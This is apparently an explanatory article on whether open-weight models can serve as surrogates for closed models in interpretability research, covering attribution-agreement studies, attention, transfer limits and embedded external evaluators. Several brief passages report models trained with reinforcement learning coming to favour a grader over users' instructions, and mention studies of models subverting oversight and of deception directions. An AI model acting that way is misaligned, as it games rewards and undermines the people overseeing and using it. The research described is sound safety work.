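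Some of this agreement would occur even if the content of the sentences didn't affect the models. For example, deleting the question tends to lower any model's confidence in its answer. To estimate how much agreement arises this way, the team shuffled one model's attributions among segments that matched in role, position, correct answer and the answer each model gave. The agreement score was 0.451 before shuffling and still 0.175 after. For the sentences of the passage alone, it fell from 0.404 to only 0.017, so the models do agree considerably about the content.

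The ceiling on r² is below 1 because an interface may return slightly different probabilities each time it receives the same input. The team ran every model five times on BoolQ. Attributions from two runs correlated at 0.953 for GPT-4o and 0.958 for GPT-4.1. The ceiling for this pair is the product of these correlations, 0.913, and every other pair has a higher ceiling. Random variation therefore explains almost none of the shortfall.

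Closed models can also change between studies. Gemini gave identical outputs in all five repeats, but its attributions correlated at only 0.925 with those from about two months earlier, which suggests that Google had changed the served model. A surrogate that has passed a check may therefore need to be rechecked later.

The floor and ceiling apply only to sentences, so the word-level figure of 0.168 should not be compared with the floor of 0.175. Agreement dropped just as much for words between open models, which give the same output on every run, so noise does not explain the drop. A sentence's meaning is often still recoverable after one word is deleted, and the models may differ more in how they handle the damaged text than in which evidence they use.

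Changing the instructions produced even less agreement. Chlenski's team tried ten alternatives to the standard instructions on 400 ANLI questions. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 agreed closely on the answers under these alternatives (prediction score 0.840), but the changes in their log-odds were almost unrelated (0.095). The noise ceiling for BoolQ may not apply here, so some of the disagreement could be random. Even so, a surrogate that responds like its target when evidence is missing may not do so when the instructions change.

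### Why the gap depends on the correct answer

The difference between 0.718 and 0.451 shrinks or reverses when the comparison covers only questions with the same correct answer, so it may not mean that models agree more on answers than on reasons.

| BoolQ questions | Prediction | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
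| "True", and both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "False", and both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

The prediction score over all questions depends both on whether the models give the same answer and on whether they are more confident on the same questions. Agreement on the answer alone can produce a high score. Suppose half of the questions are true and half false, and two models have average log-odds of 10 on the true ones and −10 on the false ones. Within each group, each model's log-odds have a standard deviation of 3 and vary independently of the other model's. Over all questions, the covariance is 100 and each variance is 109, so r² is (100/109)², or 0.84, even though it is zero among the true questions alone.

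Attributions do not have this problem. Each one is the difference between two log-odds for the same question, so any amount common to all true questions cancels out.

The reversal in the last two rows also needs caution, because keeping only questions that both models answer correctly removes all log-odds with the wrong sign, and a narrower range of values usually lowers a correlation. Chlenski and colleagues treat the comparison as a diagnostic, and it does not establish that models agree better on reasons than on answers. Even without the comparison, the attribution score of 0.451 means that a straight-line prediction from one model's attributions leaves more than half of the variation in the other's unexplained.

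Prediction agreement is still useful for choosing a surrogate. Across the 55 pairs, rankings by prediction and by attribution correlated at 0.94. A researcher could pick the open model whose answers best match the target's, but the prediction score does not measure how well the explanation will transfer.

### Attention patterns as evidence of a shared mechanism

The attention that a segment receives, averaged over all heads and layers, agreed at 0.904 between open models. This agreement does not necessarily mean that the models work in the same way, because the average attention in one model explained only 0.2% of the variation in another's attributions. Two other ways of combining the heads explained no more.

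One reason is that attention is never negative, but a sentence can count against an answer. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) adds that a model choosing between "cat" and "dog" will probably attend to words relevant to both. When Chlenski's team considered the size of each effect but not its sign, average attention explained about 20% of the variation over all segments and 14% over passage sentences. Average attention therefore gives some information about which sentences matter, but almost none about which answer they favour.

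In *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) offer an explanation of why attention agrees so well across models. They measured the attention each token of a document receives in 67 open models, summed over all heads, with each head weighted by how much it writes from that token. On average, a model's attention profile for a document correlated at 0.87 with the consensus of the other models on the same document, and at 0.02 with their consensus on a different one. Models were much less similar in how they divided attention among layers, with a correlation of 0.37 between different architectures.

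Maiorca's team found that the attention profile roughly follows each token's influence, which is how strongly small changes to that token affect the model's later predictions. In Qwen 2.5 0.5B, attention and influence correlated at 0.635. The team also proved that two models with nearly the same next-token predictions must have similar influence profiles if both respond smoothly to small changes and meet some further conditions. The proof does not cover the link between attention and influence, which the team only observed.

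Shared attention is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because models that predict the same text well would tend to have similar profiles however they compute their predictions. Maiorca and colleagues found that influence in Mamba and RWKV, which have no attention heads, matched the transformers' attention profile about as well as influence in a transformer did. Influence also differs from an attribution because it covers all later predictions and ignores direction, while an attribution concerns one answer. A sentence can therefore have a similar overall influence in two models and still push their answers in different directions.

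Averaging attention across heads may lose information that individual heads contain. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* describes a method that learns how to combine attention weights to predict the effects of deletions. It performs about as well as a method that requires much more computation because it makes many deletions for every example. The combinations are learned from deletions, so this result does not show that a simple average would work, and the method predicts effects in the model that supplied the attention. Heads in one model also do not naturally correspond to heads in another, so the learned weights could not simply be copied from a surrogate to a closed target.

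Chlenski and colleagues describe an "access-validity inversion": signals that require internal access agree well between models but predict attributions poorly, while anyone can measure attributions directly by deleting text. The inversion is clear for attention but much weaker for movement (‖Δz‖, how far a deletion shifts a model's internal state), which predicted attributions better. Over all segments, movement fits the pattern, with an agreement of 0.843 between models but only 0.108 with the size of another model's attributions. However, the instructions distort both figures, because deleting them moves every model's state a great deal and hardly changes the answer. For passage sentences alone, agreement between models fell to 0.599, and movement in one model explained 42.5% of the variation in the size of another's attributions.

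Agreement on the direction of the movement was lower, at 0.201 over all segments. Attributions can still agree despite this low score. On passage sentences, the same open models agreed at only 0.137 on alignment but at 0.394 on attribution, which combines alignment with size.

The team also read provisional log-odds from every layer of the five open models. Agreement on attributions stayed below about 0.08 in the first half of the layers, then rose to about 0.40. Usama and Chang found that representations became less alike in later layers. Both can be true, since the part of a model's state that determines the answer may become more similar across models even as the overall state becomes less so. Low agreement in the early layers may mean only that the direction from "false" to "true" has little meaning there.

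### When Qwen can explain GPT-4o

An average over thousands of questions conceals large differences between them. Chlenski and colleagues therefore looked for a way to tell when a surrogate's explanation is likely to hold, using GPT-4o as the target and Qwen 2.5 14B, its best open surrogate, in four steps:

1. Delete each sentence of the passage and measure how much the deletion weakens Qwen's own answer.
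2. Take the largest of these effects as Qwen's support, which is high when the answer rests strongly on one sentence.
3. Rank all the questions by support and separate the top third from the rest.
4. Check how often the most influential sentence for Qwen is also the most influential for GPT-4o.

In the top third of questions, Qwen identified GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82% of the time, compared with 47% for the other questions. For that top third, chance would give 29%, and choosing the sentence that shares the most words with the question would give 63%, so much of the success comes from questions whose wording points to the relevant sentence. Qwen also estimated the sizes of the effects better than word overlap did.

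The result also holds for other models. With Qwen as the surrogate, the match across the six closed models ranged from 76% to 86% in the top third and from 43% to 53% in the remaining two-thirds. With Llama 3.1 8B, the ranges were 70% to 84% and 42% to 48%. On Qwen's top third, two closed models agreed with each other 78% of the time, so Qwen matched them about as often as they matched one another.

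Support differs from confidence, and ranking questions by the surrogate's confidence did not improve the match for any target. A model can be confident in an answer without relying on any particular sentence, for instance because it learned the fact in training or because several sentences contain the same information.

The method works mainly when both models give an answer that the passage states outright. Qwen answered "true" to most of the top-third questions. When it answered "false", the match in the top third was only 53% to 68%. A statement is often false because of something the passage leaves out, and deleting parts of the passage can't show the effect of a sentence that was never there.

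Errors are a more serious gap, because people often want wrong answers explained. When a target and Qwen made the same mistake on a top-third question, they relied on the same sentence 66% to 80% of the time. When the target was wrong but Qwen was right, they did so 40% to 49% of the time, no more often than on the remaining questions.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) report a more favourable result for surrogates in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*. They altered each input 1,000 times, recorded a model's answers, and fitted a simple formula that shows which parts of the input matter. Formulas fitted to the answers of Qwen 2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters predicted GPT-4o's answers to altered inputs at least 90% as well as formulas fitted to GPT-4o's own answers.

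The two findings are compatible because Liu's team used an easier test. They applied a surrogate only to inputs where it gave the same answer as the target, and they mostly scored whether a formula predicted the right answer, not how much the log-odds changed. If altering the input changes GPT-4o's answer only 10% of the time, a formula that always predicts no change is right 90% of the time.

Liu and colleagues' practical tests are more informative. They used explanations to choose which examples to delete from GPT-4o's prompts. Random deletion could remove 46% of the examples on average without much loss of accuracy. Explanations from Qwen raised this to 55%, and explanations from GPT-4o itself raised it to 60%. Qwen's explanations thus provided about two-thirds of the improvement that GPT-4o's own provided. A surrogate can be useful for shortening prompts even if it would be a poor guide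 to any single answer.

### What the test leaves out

Chlenski's benchmarks all have a short list of allowed answers. Most people use language models to write longer text, where no single pair of tokens represents the choice and the log-odds have no obvious counterpart. The results may also apply only to chat models. In Qwen 2.5, the log-odds of the base models barely separated true statements from false ones at any size, so post-training seems to create much of the signal the team compared.

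The interfaces returned only the 19 most likely tokens, so even on true-or-false questions, one answer could be missing from the list when a model was nearly certain of the other. The team excluded these cases, which removed about a quarter of the segments for a typical pair involving GPT-4.1. The closed model was most confident on the excluded segments, so the scores describe its less certain answers better than its most confident ones.

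The test also excludes some of the models outsiders most want to understand. The paper leaves out Claude and the GPT-5 family on the grounds that they do not expose log-probabilities to users. That claim is slightly too broad for the GPT-5 family. On OpenAI's developer forum, a post titled *GPT-5.1/5.2* describes getting log-probabilities with reasoning switched off, and a reply in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* confirms that GPT-5.1 returns some. But OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* lists log-probabilities as unsupported for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, so outsiders cannot run this test on the company's current flagship models.

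The larger limit is that deleting a sentence shows that an answer depends on it, but not how the model uses it. On the capital-city prompt from the attribution graphs, one model might go from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, while another might have memorised that Dallas goes with Austin. Deleting "Dallas" would damage the answer in both, so their attributions could match perfectly even though their circuits differ.

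Two models can also share components when their attributions show low agreement. Copy-suppression heads, for example, hurt GPT-2's performance on the name task but help Pythia's. Two models could likewise contain the same circuit for finding evidence in a passage but weight that evidence differently against information learned in training.

The study therefore does not test whether GPT-4o or Gemini has the induction heads, name movers or number helices found in open models, whether an SAE latent from Llama has a counterpart in a closed model, or whether steering along matching directions would change both models' behaviour in the same way. Chlenski and colleagues conclude that "mechanistic insight does not automatically transfer to closed targets", but the internal quantities they measured are averages of attention and overall movements of the final state, not circuits or features. Their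 evidence shows only that these summaries are poor substitutes for a causal test.

Chlenski and colleagues suggest extending the work to activation patching, steering vectors and SAE features, but no one seems to have published such an extension. Researchers could begin with an open model as the target, use a circuit traced in the surrogate to predict how the target will respond to an internal intervention, and then check the prediction directly.

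## When an open-weight model can stand in for a closed one

Deleting sentences from a prompt can show what a closed model's answer depends on, but not which circuits or features produce it. To say anything about those, outsiders have to reason from open-weight models. The argument usually runs like this:

1. A mechanism recurs in the open-weight models that researchers have examined.
2. The closed model resembles those models in the respects that matter for the mechanism.
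3. The closed model therefore probably has the mechanism too.

Suppose researchers find a mechanism in all five open models they examine, and the closed model can be treated as a sixth draw from the same population. If they began with no idea how common the mechanism is, Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate of (5 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 86%, for the chance that the closed model has it too. If all five open models come from one developer and one training recipe, they may count for little more than a single observation, and the chance is closer to (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or 67%.

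Suppose there is also a 30% chance that the closed model differs so much that results from open models are no evidence about it, and that in that case the mechanism is as likely to be absent as present. The probability then falls from 86% to 0.7 × 0.86 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 75%. Finding the mechanism in a thousand more open models would raise it only to about 85%. These figures are invented, but further replications in open models do eventually stop helping, because the remaining doubt is about the closed model.

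In the rhyme experiments, most of the open models did not hold the rhyme at the line break, so a researcher reasoning from the majority would have wrongly concluded that Claude 3.5 Haiku did not either.

### How a closed model may differ

The ways in which an open-weight model must resemble a closed one depend on the mechanism being studied. Induction heads seem to need little more than attention, two layers and training text with repeated sequences, and a closed transformer almost certainly has all three. A circuit for addition also depends on how the tokenizer splits numbers. A circuit for refusing harmful requests depends on post-training, which differs between companies.

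Outsiders generally do not know how large the leading closed models are. Most published circuits come from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and size changes the role of some components. For example, induction heads in larger models matter less for learning a task from examples. Researchers could narrow the gap between the models they study and the leading closed ones by studying the strongest open-weight models, which are only months behind. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, the company estimated that it was three to six months behind, according to *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* in the newsletter Transformer.

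That estimate is about performance, and two models can perform equally well using different algorithms. The gap is also much wider for the open models whose internals researchers have studied. Several of the 2026 studies still used Gemma 2, which Google released in 2024.

Developers of closed models also mostly don't disclose architecture or training data. Training data may matter more than architecture. SAE latents matched well between Pythia and Mamba, which have different architectures but shared training data, and less well between models from different developers. The two comparisons used different methods, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that knowing a closed model is a transformer gives limited assurance that an open transformer has similar features.

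The effect of reinforcement learning after pretraining is harder to assess because most of the evidence comes from base models and ordinary chat models. Chat training left the arrangement of emotions almost unchanged in five small models, but in Mistral it brought out induction behaviour that the base version lacked. Companies now train their leading models much further with reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts at a task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) summarises joint work with OpenAI in which models came to favour the grader's preferences over users' instructions as this training went on. An open model could therefore resemble a closed one early in training but differ by the end in a way that matters for safety.

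Some open-weight models are trained with reinforcement learning, so researchers could test how much this training changes a circuit if they had checkpoints from before and after it. They still wouldn't know how closely the open model's training resembled the closed model's.

### What each kind of access allows

Even if an open-weight model matched a closed one, people using the closed product would be interacting with more than a model. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) list this as one of three problems in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, which examines what researchers can conclude from closed and open-weight models. They define a closed model strictly, as a system that takes in text, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text.

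A closed model's name may not refer to the same system from one month to the next, which has been called the versioning problem. Between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, performance on a test of recognising prime numbers varied by up to 60%. Companies also retire old models. Both of those GPT-3.5 versions are gone, so no one can repeat the test on them.

The credit-assignment problem is that a product's behaviour may not come from its language model. The product may add a hidden system prompt, web search, a calculator, or filters that block some answers. Suppose a researcher finds a direction in Llama that causes refusals, and a closed product refuses the same requests. If a separate filter blocks those requests, the model inside the product may have no such direction. Similarly, a product that always adds correctly may be using a calculator, in which case its correct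 answers would not be evidence that its model has number helices.

Text output also leaves out information that researchers need, which Michaelov and colleagues call the information-restriction problem. In one of their examples, a camper forgets her pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead. A researcher may want to know whether a model assigns a higher probability to "leaves" than to "water", but a text-only system returns only the word it generates, which may be neither. Asking the system for its probabilities does not solve this, because a language model has no direct access to its own output distribution.

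The table gives their verdict on six research goals.

| Research goal | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some system can do a task | yes | yes |
| Produce solutions that someone can check | yes | yes |
| Measure what a model does | only with a fixed version | yes |
| Compare models | only if researchers can also separate the model from the product | yes |
| Explain behaviour from outputs | only if they also get more than text | yes |
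| Explain behaviour from internals | no | sometimes |

A company could in principle meet the conditions in the "only" entries, for instance by letting users choose an exact version and promising to keep it available, but Michaelov and colleagues know of none that does. The last row has "sometimes" because weights alone cannot show why a mechanism formed. That may require the training data, the training code, intermediate checkpoints or several seeds. Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM come with data, code and checkpoints, but many open-weight models do not.

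The verdict on closed models is a little too harsh for those with richer interfaces. For example, log-probabilities from GPT-4o were enough to measure which sentences its answers depended on. Michaelov and colleagues acknowledge that some interfaces return probabilities, but point out that these cover only a few tokens and that companies don't explain how they calculate them.

A more important limit is that the framework does not establish whether findings about an open model apply to a closed one. Michaelov and colleagues show that a study of OLMo can support reliable conclusions about OLMo, but not that those conclusions hold for Claude. A researcher who wants to understand a product that millions of people use, and switches to an open model, gets more reliable results that are less relevant to that product. Michaelov and colleagues recommend using currently deployed systems for research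 on how AI affects people, because that research is about the products themselves.

How much this matters depends on the claim. One model is enough to show that something is possible. For example, the Texas-to-California swap in Gemma 2 2B showed that a small language model can use an unstated intermediate step, and no fact about Claude or GPT could overturn that. A claim that most language models do so needs evidence from a varied sample, and a claim about a particular version of GPT needs evidence about that version.

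Existence proofs from open models can still be useful to developers of closed ones. If an open model contains a direction that makes it deceive users, a developer has a reason to look for a similar direction in its own model. The open model does not have to be typical, because the developer can check its own model directly. An outsider without that access can only infer from open models what the closed model contains, which is a weaker argument.

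### The dispute over surrogates

Developers of closed models also study open ones. Anthropic's work on the Assistant Axis, a direction that tracks how far a model has moved from its usual assistant character, used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers could have studied Claude, so their choice is some evidence that open models are informative. But there are other reasons to choose open models. Researchers can publish every detail without exposing a product, and anyone can repeat the work. Anthropic can also test privately whether a result holds in Claude.

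The best argument for surrogates is that other researchers can repeat the work. Google DeepMind released the Gemma Scope SAEs, so other groups can check findings that rely on them. If Zhong's team had kept their clock and pizza networks closed, other researchers would have had much more trouble challenging the original account of how those networks add. For some purposes, a result about Gemma that ten groups have tried to refute is more useful than a result about Claude that only Anthropic can test.

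OpenAI has released the open-weight gpt-oss models alongside its closed ones, and Google has released the Gemma models, which it says draw on the same research and technology as its closed Gemini models. These are natural stand-ins because a developer is likely to reuse its tokenizer, data sources and training methods, but models from the same developer can still differ. They agreed only slightly better on attributions than models from different developers, and only the largest Gemma 3 model represented a rhyme at the line break. A developer could make its open models much more useful by reporting which published findings about them also hold in its closed ones.

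Sceptics point out that no one has established when findings transfer between models. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey et al., 2025) lists this as an unsolved problem. Even between two open models, SAEs are often too unstable to determine whether a feature in one exists in the other.

Transfer can also fail in ways that the usual evidence does not show. In Hong's replication, emotion vectors tracked preferences in Llama much as they had in Claude, and only steering revealed a difference. Hong could not have steered a closed model, and so would have missed that difference.

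The two sides disagree mainly about what researchers want from open models. Researchers have good reason to use them to learn what language models can contain, or to develop and check methods. The sceptics' objections apply to claims about a particular closed model, especially when a safety decision depends on those claims. An open model can suggest where to look in the closed one and what to expect, but a wrong expectation does little harm only if someone then checks the closed model.

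### Outsiders inside the companies

A few outsiders may soon be able to look inside closed models. Until recently, third-party evaluators mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, according to GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026). Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that evaluators often received only the final checkpoint, shortly before public release.

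METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, got more access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Companies provided their most capable internal models and the raw chains of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. But chains of thought are output, and they may not match the computation that produces them. METR could also disclose only the non-public information that the companies approved.

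Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's published conclusions, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require METR to redact some sensitive information.

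Employee-like access might extend to weights and activations, since some of Anthropic's employees study them. But the stated purpose of that access is to assess risk, and the report METR produced in its first weeks in the role, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them.

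Anthropic says the redactions removed information that could help other developers move faster. Its October announcement also lists details of computing power and training as examples of what it cannot share publicly. An outsider would need those details to judge whether an open model resembles Claude, so the arrangement could help METR, but no one else, with the argument that an open model can stand in for Claude.

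OpenAI followed on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the company as offering them some of the resources its own researchers have, including checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what each assessment needs. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, so an assessor who has one could in principle inspect the model's internals, if the terms allow it.

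| Group at OpenAI | Access | What it will publish |
|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | model internals, for monitoring and debugging training | some findings; its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
| Apollo Research | selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring records | two reports |
| METR | samples from checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one large reinforcement-learning run | its own findings |
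| Transluce | a handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected evaluations, transcripts | one report, covering only released models |

Of the four, only Goodfire is explicitly assigned to analyse model internals. It will use its own interpretability platform to help OpenAI find and fix problems during training. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. Goodfire's analysis could produce the most direct evidence about mechanisms in a current closed model, but OpenAI's researchers will see most of that evidence first, and outsiders may never see some of it.

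The other groups will mainly study behaviour. METR will search for misconduct in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, and can set its own priorities within that run. Apollo will investigate whether training rewards models for subverting oversight and whether their reasoning would reveal that they were doing so. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its terms in detail but does not mention weights or activations. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to review how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

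OpenAI can ask the groups to remove confidential information from their reports. In Apollo's case, this can include the evidence behind a conclusion, though OpenAI may not request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Both Apollo and Transluce may publicly describe how the restrictions affected their conclusions. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot and will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

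These terms fall short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Transluce states that its own access is not comparable to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at another organisation, Nightingale, warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result.

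Everyone else still has no access to the internals of these models. A university researcher who finds a circuit in Qwen and wants to know whether GPT or Claude has it can only send prompts and read the outputs. An embedded team could answer this question without revealing much. The researcher would publish the circuit and predict the effect of an intervention, the team would run that intervention on the closed model, and the company would let the team report whether the prediction held. Even with the layer numbers and architecture redacted, a yes or no would be direct evidence about the closed model, which studying more open models cannot provide. OpenAI's announced assessments cover alignment, safeguards and monitoring, and none has the stated aim of testing whether mechanisms from open models recur in closed ones.
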